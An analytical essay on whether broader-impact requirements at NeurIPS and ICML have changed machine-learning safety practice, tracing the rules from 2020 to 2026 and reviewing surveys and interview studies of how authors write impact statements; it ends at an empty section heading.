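# Do Broader-Impact Requirements at Machine Learning Conferences Change Safety Practice?

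## What the requirement is and what it was meant to change

A broader-impact requirement obliges researchers to discuss the possible social consequences of their work, including harmful ones, in their papers. Such rules began in machine learning in 2020, when the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) asked for a "broader impact statement" in every submission. They have since replaced the statement with questions in a checklist, while the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks for a short impact statement. Supporters of these rules want researchers to think about harm before they publish, and hope that some will change what they build, test and release.

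It is harder to establish whether the rules have had that effect than whether authors comply with them, since statements are easy to count. A decision to withhold a model, or to test it for misuse, leaves much less of a trace, and a researcher may make it for reasons unrelated to a conference.

### Conferences and peer review

In computer science the conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk is a step towards a journal article. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the big conferences review full papers and that researchers often rate them as highly as journals, or higher. Acceptance affects careers and funding, and most submissions are not accepted. ICML accepted 26.6% of 24,661 submissions in 2026. The main track of NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections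 on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Organisers who change what a submission must contain therefore affect a large part of the field at once.

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) sets out the review procedure. Authors upload an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, plus references and checklist, by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers, themselves researchers, read and score it. An area chair oversees them and makes a first decision with a senior area chair, and the program chairs run the whole process. Reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June and authors saw the reviews on 22 July, according to the calendar for the datasets track, which keeps the same timetable (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors then had five days to reply to the criticisms in a rebuttal. They could report new results in it but could not upload a revised paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair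 then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair talked among themselves for another week.

A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can flag the paper for comment by separate ethics reviewers. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can, regardless of its scientific merit.

### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 rule

The idea of using peer review in this way came from the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. Its members proposed it in a March 2018 blog post, which they reissued as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021). They complained that computer scientists describe the expected benefits of their work but leave out the possible harms, as if medical researchers reported what a treatment cures and never its side effects. They wanted reviewers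 to insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with supporting references. As a first test of what is reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already received significant press coverage.

Hecht and colleagues propose that reviewers reject papers for failing to discuss possible harms, but not for the harms themselves. In their example, reviewers would reject a paper on predicting illness from people's social media data unless it rigorously discussed the risks of privacy loss and discrimination. They would still publish papers that would do more harm than good even after allowing for future laws and safeguards. But they want the community to consider a researcher's record of choosing such projects when it makes decisions about jobs and promotion.

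Even so, the proposers expected the technology itself to improve. In one of their examples, the inventor of a new platform for online piecework should ideally design it so that it does not drive down pay or, failing that, say what laws would be needed. They also foresaw that some authors would paste in boilerplate, which they discouraged but thought better than the status quo, in which papers almost never considered negative impacts. They were assuming that boilerplate does no harm of its own, which is open to dispute.

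In early 2020, the NeurIPS program chairs required papers to include a statement covering ethical aspects and future societal consequences, good and bad, "in order to provide a balanced perspective" (*Call For Papers*, 2020). They also reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Deborah Raji, then a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, explained the change by pointing to ethically questionable work that conferences had published the previous year, such as an algorithm for generating comments that could spread misinformation. She added that industry turns research into products so fast that there is little time to reconsider it after publication. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020), the abstract of a workshop at that year's conference, Ashurst, Campbell and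 colleagues saw the new measures as an admission that existing research norms had failed to deal with the effects of AI research. Some of the concern was about papers that NeurIPS itself had published.

Others objected from the start. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto told VentureBeat that the policy would trivialise important issues. The workshop organisers reported a related worry, that AI researchers are poorly equipped to reason about social effects and that the work needs people with other expertise.

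### From rule to changed research

The organisers never explained how the requirement was meant to change research. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the fullest early analysis of the rule, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) complained that NeurIPS had said little about its precise purpose, which might have been to raise awareness, anticipate impacts, catch unethical research, or some mixture of these. Supporters presumably expected that having to write about harm would make authors think about it, and so find and disclose risks. The disclosure, or a reviewer's response to it, would then lead someone to change the work.

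An author can meet the requirement by writing a paragraph without reflecting on anything. Prunkl and colleagues expected researchers close to a deadline to work on the paper rather than the statement, particularly if the statement hardly affected acceptance. An author who does reflect may see a serious risk and leave it out, or write about a minor one instead, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to prefer that their researchers do so.

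The step from disclosure to changed work looks the weakest because conferences see a project when it is done, whereas university ethics boards and grant panels usually see it before it begins. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that by the time reviewers read a submission, the authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. An author who notices a route to misuse in the last week can still withhold the model, add a test or soften a claim, but can't pick a different problem until the next project. Reviewers have some leverage because they can raise or lower a score, but they lose it once the paper is rejected and the authors take it elsewhere.

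In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) took early reflection to be part of the goal. To encourage it, she proposed that authors discuss impacts in the section on related research and cite critical work by people who study the potential harms. Researchers often write that section first, so they might notice a problem while there was still time to adjust. She was not very confident this would make a difference in many cases.

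Prunkl and colleagues expected benefits in anticipation, action, reflection and coordination, some of which would extend beyond the individual paper. Authors know their methods better than outsiders do, so they might spot applications and technical failures that nobody else would, and spot them sooner. That would shorten the lag between a new technology and the rules that govern it. Researchers could then look for technical fixes, officials could prepare policy, and the public could put pressure on companies. Over the years, the habit of writing statements might lead a generation of researchers to choose useful problems without prompting. A large body of statements would also show where the field agrees and disagrees about risks.

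But they also list several dangers. Statements might be uninformative, biased or speculative. Requiring a short paragraph might suggest that anyone can quickly work out the social consequences of a technology, which would trivialise ethics and crowd out serious study. Researchers might come to resent the subject, or divide over it along political or institutional lines. They might conclude that ethics is a formality to complete at the end, or that harm is a matter for individual authors when reducing it takes a collective effort. A statement that overstates the benefits or omits the worst risk might also give readers and authors a false sense of security.

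Of these dangers, a false sense of security causes the most trouble for anyone measuring success. The others mostly mean that the rule achieves little for the effort it takes. With a false sense of security, disclosure rises but caution falls, so a study that counts disclosures would show progress while things got worse. These were predictions, drawn largely from experience with ethics boards and grant applications, and Prunkl and colleagues said that success was not guaranteed.

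### Three outcomes

Since the purpose was vague, "did it work?" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Disclosure is what authors tell readers about risk. It has increased if, among comparable papers, a larger share name a specific harm, or if papers name more harms or describe them more precisely. The number of statements is a poor measure of disclosure because an author can opt out by writing that social impact does not apply to the paper, which satisfies the rule without disclosing anything.

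Research choices are what authors study, how they study it and what they release. A change in these choices has to show up in the project, not just in the prose. Nishi and colleagues count changes to methods, such as data, models or experimental design, and changes to procedures, such as consent, access or release, but they class a rewritten discussion of harms or limitations as rhetorical. Mitigation, meaning a step that reduces a harm, can be either a research change or a rhetorical one. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) distinguish authors who propose a mitigation from authors who carry one out, and only carrying it out changes the research.

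A safety evaluation is a reported test of whether a system causes or enables harm, such as a measurement of how often a model helps with fraud or how its errors differ between groups of people. A rise in the share of capability papers that include such a test would count as a change in practice. Capability papers are those whose main contribution is a system or method that performs better or does something new. Papers about safety are excluded because a conference could accept many more of them without other researchers changing what they do. Adding a safety evaluation is also a research choice, but it merits a separate count because it gives readers evidence about a harm, while a broader-impact statement may give them only a guess. The rules only weakly encourage these evaluations. Under the current NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure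 people, but they can do that without running any tests.

A broader-impact requirement can change what a paper discloses without changing the research or its release. Suppose a team has built a system that copies a person's voice from five seconds of recording. Without the requirement, the team submits nine pages on accuracy and speed. With it, the team adds a paragraph explaining that criminals could use the system for telephone fraud, that someone could forge a politician's speech, and that future work should develop detectors. The paper now discloses two harms instead of none and proposes a mitigation, but the training data, model, experiments and public download link are unchanged.

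Putting the model behind an access agreement would have changed the team's research choices, and measuring how often the copied voices get past a bank's voice check would have added a safety evaluation to the paper. Research can also change without any disclosure. A team that thinks about fraud at the planning stage and drops the project produces no paper, so studies that compare papers will miss the change. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work on flagged papers.

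### Before, after and the missing comparison

Suppose 10% of papers named a harm in the year before a rule and 60% in the year after (these figures are invented too). The rule's effect is the difference between 60% and the share that would have named a harm in that same year without the rule. Nobody can observe that share, which is called the counterfactual. If public worry about AI would have raised the share to 25% anyway, the rule contributed 35 percentage points rather than the full 50-point increase.

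Changes in safety practice around 2020 could have had causes other than the broader-impact statement. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) lists four other conferences, in language processing, computer vision and machine learning, that had taken steps to set ethical expectations. NeurIPS also introduced ethical criteria for reviewers in the same year as the statement, so even a change that came from NeurIPS might not have come from the statement.

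The papers changed as well. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at 30,709. The 2025 program chairs said the community was expanding into new topics, including large language models. If more papers deal with systems that the public uses, more will include mentions of misuse or tests for it, even if no author has changed their habits.

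Few authors would have written a separate paragraph on social impact unprompted, so if many such paragraphs appear in the year a conference starts requiring them, the requirement is very probably the main reason. The same inference is much weaker for safety evaluations, which researchers have many other reasons to run. A conference without a requirement can serve as an imperfect comparison, because the same people submit to several conferences and follow the same habits at each.

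The cleanest solution is to assign a policy at random. Kim and colleagues did this at ICML 2026 for a different policy, on reviewers' use of language models. They randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to either a ban or limited use. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, while reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. Because assignment was random, the policy is the likely explanation for the longer reviews. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a language model anyway, so the effect of the rule is not the same as the effect of obeying it.

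The studies of impact requirements include no such experiment. A reader who commented on Hullman's post proposed exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers and checking a year later whether their effects on society look any worse. Authors would have to learn their group before starting the project, or the trial would test only the rule's effect on finished work. Many researchers co-author several papers and would end up in both groups. And if the requirement works mainly by slowly changing the whole field's norms, it would also affect the exempt authors, and the trial would find no difference.

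## How the NeurIPS and ICML rules have changed since 2020

Without a trial, researchers have to compare papers written under different rules, so they need to know what each rule required and what authors risked by writing very little. NeurIPS required a separate statement only in 2020. ICML began requiring one in 2024, three years after NeurIPS dropped it, and gave authors two sentences to paste in if they had nothing to add.

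### The 2020 statement at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS limited submissions to eight pages of content but let authors put the broader impact statement on extra pages, alongside the references. NeurIPS (2020) explained in its frequently asked questions for authors that everyone had to include the section. Authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The organisers supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for these authors. For others, they provided partly written sentences about positive impact, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed.

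A long statement therefore took time to write but did not use up page space, and opting out had almost no downside. Authors also had a reason to hold back, because a vivid account of misuse might lead a reviewer to flag the paper, while a bland paragraph would probably go unnoticed.

Sources conflict on whether reviewers saw the statements. NeurIPS instructed authors to include the section in the version submitted for review, and said it would ask reviewers to check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately. But Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat in early 2020 that the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to protect anonymous review. The instructions are better evidence of what authors faced, because they were the official guidance and the organisers were still updating them in October.

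### Whether a bad statement could sink a paper

Accounts of the 2020 rules also seem inconsistent about rejection. In the same guidance, the organisers said they could not reject a submission solely on the basis of its broader impact section. But in the call for papers, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Its examples were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog compared making sense of the official messages to doing a puzzle.

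The two positions are compatible because one is about the statement and the other is about the research. Ashurst and colleagues list the statement and the new ethical criteria for reviewers as separate mechanisms. A face-recognition paper with a thoughtful statement could still be rejected because of how its authors had collected the images. A paper on a faster optimisation method would not be rejected for one dismissive line about society if its technical reviews were good. According to Littman, technical reviewers would judge only the technical contribution, and a flagged paper would also need approval from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics.

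A weak broader impact statement could still hold up a paper, but only after someone had flagged the paper for ethics review. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reproduces the program chairs' account. They rejected four papers for ethical reasons and accepted others conditionally, in some cases requiring a thorough revision of the broader impact section. The blogger added that outsiders could not tell what criteria the chairs had used for the four rejections.

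These rules are much milder than what Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018. Their central idea was that reviewers should reject papers for failing to discuss harm. NeurIPS recommended their paper to authors as background reading but did not adopt that idea. It required authors to write an impact statement, and the organisers promised in advance that the statement's quality would not decide whether a paper was accepted.

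### The 2021 checklist

The 2021 program chairs replaced the statement with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) say they drew on a survey of 2020 authors, discussion at that year's workshop on broader impacts, the practices of other communities, and conversations with researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it.

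In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that authors previously had no public guidelines on which practices or outcomes counted as ethically relevant. They call the 2020 effort "an experiment in learning for the field" and cite requests for more structure and transparency, including one from Prunkl and colleagues. Their guidelines cover possible harm from a method or application, such as injury or serious environmental damage, and the conduct of the research itself, such as whether the data contain personal information.

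Beygelzimer and colleagues also wanted authors to think about these matters earlier, so they put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would notice the questions while writing. This is a reasonable response to statements being written on deadline day, but the questions come after the references, where authors can easily ignore them until the end.

Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a short justification or point to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs generally preferred "yes", but they told authors that "no" was acceptable in some cases and would not be grounds for rejection. The chairs also asked only about negative impacts, whereas in 2020 authors had to discuss good and bad outcomes. Authors could therefore no longer comply easily by filling the section with benefits.

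The change to the page limit probably had the strongest effect on incentives. The impact statement was outside the eight-page limit in 2020, but from 2021 any discussion of social impact had to fit within the limit, which the chairs raised to nine pages to make room. An author who wrote a full page on impact still had eight pages for the science, but one who wrote nothing on it had nine. Even half a page on misuse took up about 6% of the paper. The chairs encouraged authors to prioritize social impact when using the extra page, but authors could use it for another experiment, which is more likely to persuade a technical reviewer.

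Counting broader-impact text toward the page limit has some merit. Authors add filler when the text doesn't count, whereas an author who gives up a paragraph of results to describe a risk presumably thinks the risk matters. A drop in the amount written after 2020 could therefore mean that authors cut empty sentences or that they cut warnings readers needed.

The chairs also promised to instruct reviewers to reward authors, rather than punish them, for being open about limitations and possible harm. This reduces the risk that candour will count against a paper. But authors who kept quiet had similar protection, because they could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. The incentive to be frank therefore depended on authors believing that reviewers would actually give them credit, and reviewers vary in whether they do.

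### The Code of Ethics and the present NeurIPS rules

NeurIPS kept the checklist and, according to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2023), added a general Code of Ethics in April 2023. Authors that year still answered a question about negative social impacts. The question, which Hullman quotes in her post, began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", so authors first had to decide whether it applied to them.

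Under its current code, NeurIPS asks researchers to consider safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. They should also communicate the known or anticipated consequences of their work openly, for instance through the checklist or a separate section. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity, and can revoke a paper's publication status for a violation. For most papers, though, the code only requires authors to consider harm and be open about it, and it does not specify how much they must write.

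Flagged papers go to ethics review. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) states that the main purpose of this review is to give authors critical feedback to incorporate into their papers. The conference rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases, when authors have grossly violated its principles. As in 2020, the discussion of impact is separate from the power to reject.

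NeurIPS has not brought back the separate broader-impact section. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they did not need a section called "broader impacts" but should still consider potential negative impacts, which they could discuss anywhere in the paper within the page limit. The 2026 handbook contains the same instruction. Under that handbook, NeurIPS may reject papers that do not meet the submission requirements without considering their merits. Authors must therefore complete the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is typically still not a reason for rejection.

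An author could probably also put several paragraphs about misuse in an appendix without losing room for results, at the risk that no reviewer would see them. The handbook lists the supplementary material among the places where a discussion of impact may go "if appropriate". Appendices do not count towards the nine pages, and reviewers do not have to read supplementary material. The organisers do not explain how the appendix option fits with the rule that the discussion must respect the page limit.

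The rules have become stricter in one respect. In 2021, accepted papers could be published without the checklist. Now they must include it, so readers can see an unexplained "n/a" beside the question on social impact. This puts some pressure on authors who care about their reputation, but it comes from readers after publication and has no direct effect on acceptance.

### ICML's impact statement

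In its 2023 paper guidelines, which it based on the NeurIPS checklist, ICML asked whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts, and it told reviewers to consider the guidelines in their evaluations. ICML first required an impact statement in its call for papers for the 2024 conference.

For that call, ICML reused the 2020 NeurIPS wording almost unchanged. Authors had to write about the wider effects their research might have, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", but ICML left out the NeurIPS instruction to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement goes in its own section before the references and does not count towards the eight-page limit.

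ICML also told authors that they often need no substantial discussion, because the implications of their work are the well-established ones that come with advancing machine learning. It offered these authors a default statement that they may copy verbatim. In it, they state that their paper "presents work whose goal is to advance the field of Machine Learning" and that there are "many potential societal consequences of our work", but "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In 2026 ICML corrected "none which" to "none of which" without changing the substance.

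This exemption is more generous than the one NeurIPS gave in 2020. Authors who opted out at NeurIPS had to say, in effect, that their work had no foreseeable consequences, which a reader could refute by naming an obvious one. The ICML statement is much harder to refute because authors admit that there are many consequences and say only that they feel none needs mentioning.

The condition for using the default is also hard to reconcile with the original case for impact statements. Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to begin with the harms that the press had already covered widely. At ICML, an author could argue that such a harm is well established and so needs no discussion. A researcher presenting a better image generator, for example, could leave out fake photographs because everyone knows that image generators can produce them. ICML may have meant the condition to cover only the vague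 and general effects of progress in the field, but the wording does not exclude the broader reading.

A full impact statement at ICML takes time to write but does not count towards the page limit, and the default statement takes a few seconds to add. Leaving the section out is the main risk, because ICML rejects without review any paper that does not conform to its policies. On the 2024 review form, ICML asked reviewers whether authors had adequately addressed negative impacts and told them to suggest improvements if not. A reviewer could lower a score for a thin statement, and ICML's calls for papers contain no assurance like the one NeurIPS gave in 2020. But it would be hard to penalise an author much for using text that the organisers had supplied.

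ICML did try to discourage careless use of the default by warning authors that their statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review". The deterrent is therefore the chance of a flag multiplied by the damage from having claimed that nothing needed highlighting. This is close to zero for a paper on convergence rates, but for one on voice cloning it might be enough to make the authors write a proper paragraph. In theory, then, the design concentrates effort on risky papers. However, it depends on authors recognising that their work is risky, and those who have not thought about misuse are the most likely to paste in the default. A frank paragraph might also cause the paper to be flagged.

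The rules about content have become looser. Under ICML's *Publication Ethics* for 2024, authors had to explain their decisions and potential mitigations whenever their methods, applications or data carried risks. In the 2025 version, this duty covers only risks "directly associated" with the work, and ICML strongly encourages mitigations but does not expect them. Authors also need not comprehensively address some risks, particularly those that arise when others apply general-purpose methods in unforeseeable or speculative ways. For papers about weapons, the 2024 rule was that authors should include a recommendation on reducing the risks, and the 2025 rule is that they may suggest one. The 2025 provisions remain in ICML's *Research Ethics* for 2026.

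ICML had a fair reason to exempt speculative uses of general-purpose methods, since Prunkl and colleagues had warned that impact statements might be speculative. But they had also hoped that authors would spot applications nobody else had thought of. The exemption allows authors not to try, and many capability papers describe general-purpose methods.

In all three years, ICML has told authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement. The default statement would not satisfy this rule, which presumably applies to most people who train a language model on text from the web.

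The other changes are smaller. In its 2025 call, ICML specified that ethics reviewers cannot reject papers but program chairs can in extreme cases. It also made the statement optional for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. On 8 May, more than three months after the submission deadline, it added a link to a guide to writing impact statements that dated from NeurIPS 2020. ICML exempted position papers again in 2026, saying that the paper itself should explain the impact.

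Since 2025, ICML has also required a lay summary of each accepted paper, written for people outside the field. ICML justified this by the public's growing interest in machine learning, and ICML (2026) continued the requirement. ICML did not ask authors in either year's call to mention risks in the summary, so a good summary may describe a system clearly but leave out what could go wrong. Authors write the summary after acceptance, so a poor one cannot affect the decision.

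ICML now publishes the originally submitted version of every accepted paper, along with the reviews and the discussion. This is useful to researchers who study impact statements, because anyone can check whether a statement changed between submission and publication, and whether a reviewer had asked for the change. ICML had published its 2026 call by 12 December 2025, so on the same timetable the 2027 rules would appear around the end of 2026.

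### Hullman's alternative

Hullman found the ICML default "slightly amusing" because it sounded like what she would expect authors to think anyway, namely that their work matters enormously to society in ways they have no room to describe. She criticized the free-standing statement more seriously. She and Priyanka Nanayakkara had studied the NeurIPS statements, and many that they read mentioned privacy or fairness without engaging with any research on the topic. She asked why, if social consequences are important and hard to foresee, anyone would expect a few sentences written at the last minute to address them adequately.

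Her proposal, to discuss impacts alongside related research and cite critical work, was meant to have other benefits besides getting people to think about them earlier. Authors have little incentive to be forthright about the harms of their own work, but the critics they would cite do not have quite the same reason to hold back. Authors also find it hard to tell how reviewers use an impact statement, but they know what to expect if they overlook a relevant earlier paper. People with technical training could start with what specialists have written about the social effects and add their own view only where the specialists had missed something.

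Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on the harms of their work before anyone deploys it. Hullman agreed that authors understand the details better than most critics. But she thought it was contradictory to claim both that the consequences take careful reflection to see and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

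A commenter on the post objected that her plan would make things worse. Authors close to the deadline would cite any critical paper they could find, even if it was bad or the research was too new to have been critiqued. Critics would rush to publish the standard critique of each popular method, and authors would keep copying that citation for years after better work had appeared. The commenter thought an empty statement at least only wastes time.

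This objection is strong because it relies on Hullman's own account of incentives. An author who would paste in a default sentence will probably paste in a citation too. But a reviewer who knows the literature can tell when a citation is irrelevant, and has no comparable way to test an author's feeling that nothing needs highlighting. Hullman accepted that her plan might create some extra work and an industry of its own, but she was less pessimistic about the overall result. She assumed that authors could still choose not to address impacts in low-risk papers. If so, the ICML design's central weakness would remain, because authors would still decide for themselves whether their work was low-risk.

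Her plan would also leave ICML authors less room for the rest of the paper, because related work in the main paper counts towards the eight-page limit and the present impact statement does not. NeurIPS authors can already do what she suggests, since they may discuss impacts wherever they like, but they don't have to. Hullman noted that someone could test whether authors find the task easier, and write better statements, when they treat it as part of related work.

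### The rules by conference and year

The last column of the table covers poor discussion of impact in an otherwise acceptable paper. It does not cover ethics review, after which program chairs at both conferences can reject a paper because of the research itself.

| Conference and year | What authors must provide | Cost in space | Least an author can write | Can a poor discussion alone sink the paper? |
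|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Broader impact statement on good and bad outcomes | None; outside the 8 pages | One-sentence opt-out, for theoretical or very general work | No |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Checklist, including negative impacts | Any discussion counts towards 9 pages | "No" or "n/a" | No |
| NeurIPS 2025 and 2026 | Checklist, under the 2023 Code of Ethics | Any discussion counts towards 9 pages, though appendices do not | "No" or "n/a", visible in the published paper | Typically not |
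| ICML 2023 | No statement; guidelines ask about negative impacts | No separate allowance | Nothing | Unlikely; one factor in review |
| ICML 2024 | Impact statement | None; outside the 8 pages | Default statement | Unlikely, but omitting it risks rejection without review |
| ICML 2025 | As in 2024, plus a lay summary after acceptance; statement optional for position papers | None | Default statement | As in 2024 |
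| ICML 2026 | As in 2025; position papers need neither text | None | Default statement | As in 2024 |

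## How much time and thought authors give the statements

The rules at both conferences let authors write very little. Researchers can't tell from a finished statement how long its author thought about it, so they have had to ask authors. Most of what they know about the first year comes from a survey with 50 respondents.

### The 2020 survey

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had handled the new NeurIPS requirement. The two, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through Slack channels, mailing lists and social media. Of the 50 respondents, 72% were academics, a third were graduate students, and 37 (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

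The vast majority of these submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and 83.8% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Almost half said it was not challenging. Some who found it hard worked on theory so far from any application that they felt they were speculating. Others, including one who wrote "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," saw the statement as a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously.

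More than 75% of respondents believed reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Still, 43.2% were confident their own was adequate. Respondents were right to see little incentive to work on the statements, because NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely for its statement. Most of those who spent under an hour also had a paper accepted, so they had little reason to spend longer the next time. Those who sought help had proportionately fewer rejections, but there were only about six of them, and Abuhamad and Rheault drew no conclusion from the difference.

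Of all 50 respondents, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, though they did not necessarily oppose the requirement itself. Some found the phrase too broad, and some felt unqualified to judge the impact of their own work. When asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of statements.

### What 50 volunteers can show

Fifty answers would leave a lot of uncertainty even if Abuhamad and Rheault had sampled researchers at random. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 92% for the share who wrote the statement without outside help, and from about 42% to 69% for the share who rejected the framing. Because the second interval extends below 50%, the survey can't establish that most researchers rejected the framing.

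The bigger problem is that the respondents chose themselves. The confidence intervals don't account for this, and a larger sample of volunteers wouldn't fix it. People with strong feelings about the requirement, in either direction, are more likely to open a survey about it. Successful authors also seem to have answered more often than others, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions but most of the respondents who wrote their statements fastest had a paper accepted.

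A sample like this can show that an attitude exists, but not how common it is. It is reasonably good evidence that some authors treated the statement as a formality and others found it worthwhile. The finding on time is probably the most reliable, because authors who spent little time on the statement were probably also less likely to answer the survey. The typical author may therefore have spent even less time than the respondents.

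NeurIPS surveyed its 2020 authors, which could have answered much of this question, but it does not appear to have published the results. Only a general conclusion is public, which Beygelzimer and colleagues drew from the survey and other sources when they introduced the checklist. They did not say how many authors responded or whether the survey included a question about time spent on the statements.

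### What stops researchers from looking ahead, and from acting

For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. All 20 did applied work, and nine worked mainly in AI. All of them said researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so as a regular part of a project. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

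The interviewees all agreed that consequences matter, but this is weak evidence, since few people would tell an interviewer otherwise. The admissions of neglect are more believable because they are unflattering.

The interviewees thought about consequences when a grant application, a university ethics board or a conference statement required them to. This supports the requirement, because little else prompted many of them to do so. But one complained that such statements make researchers think about society when they are writing, rather than when they are designing studies.

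Researchers said they didn't try to anticipate the effects of their work mainly because they had no method for it and because academic careers reward fast publication. Junior researchers often assumed that their supervisors had already spotted any problem. Several researchers relied on their university's ethics board, although US federal rules bar those boards from weighing consequences for society at large.

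Even when researchers can see a possible harm, they may decide that it is someone else's responsibility. Some interviewees thought good intentions made harm unlikely, or considered their prototypes too far from the public to matter. Others felt they had no control over how people used their work. One had contributed to a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. They had not anticipated this but had come to terms with it, since it was "kind of why they were funding us". Two who discovered harmful effects after publication wanted to update their papers, but found they would have to retract them or add substantial new results.

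Thirteen of the 20 researchers described changing a later decision because of an unintended consequence. Some adjusted or dropped a project, and one changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of her work. Most were reacting to problems that had already occurred, and writing an impact statement played no part in their decisions. In at least one case, though, a doctoral student's supervisor turned down an idea at the outset because it could be misused.

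*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) reports that 16 of 25 industry researchers said they start considering the impact statement only close to the deadline. All but two initially confused the consequences of a technology with the protection of research participants. An author with that misconception could write a sincere statement about protecting participants and leave out the technology's consequences.

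A junior researcher in the same study had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but kept quiet to avoid being "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another published a paper on a model's limitations, then found that a product team had already built the model into new features. Conferences can do little about either problem. Nishi and colleagues interviewed three researchers whose papers had been flagged, and they also said peer review shaped the presentation of their work more than the research.

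### Whether two hours is enough

Some of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents valued the thinking more than the text. One said the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Defenders can add that even brief reflection can matter. Someone who has spent a year building a voice-copying system can quickly see that fraudsters would want to use it, and a theorist may reasonably conclude within minutes that there is nothing to discuss. The requirement also takes fairly little time. At an hour per paper, the 9,467 submissions of 2020 would have taken nearly five years of one person's full-time work, which is little compared with the benefit if even a handful of teams held back something dangerous.

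Some evidence suggests that an hour or two can be productive. As part of the industry study, 15 research interns at a large US technology company had a template of 16 questions about a current project for a week. The questions covered the people their work might affect, the ways it could cause harm and the possible mitigations. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on the template, ranging from 25 to 150, so most took no longer than the authors in the 2020 survey. Twelve of the 15 agreed that it had convinced them, or further convinced them, to grapple with possible harms. One intern had assumed that the technology they were developing for blind people could have no negative impact, but after filling in the template, they identified unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

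The interns had detailed prompts, and 12 of the 15 had not yet reached the writing stage, advantages that most NeurIPS authors lacked in 2020. However, the interns were paid volunteers who rated their own experience, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the planned design change took place. Eight did not agree that they would use the template again. One said it was long and that they would need a proper incentive to fill it in for other projects. This supports requiring some exercise of this kind, though perhaps not at the submission deadline.

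*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of one subfield, suggests requiring the statements when authors register their abstracts, a week before the full paper is due. Authors would then no longer write them in the last hours before the deadline, but a week is still too short to redesign most projects. The review also criticises the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious, and warns that it leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

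### A language model as checklist assistant

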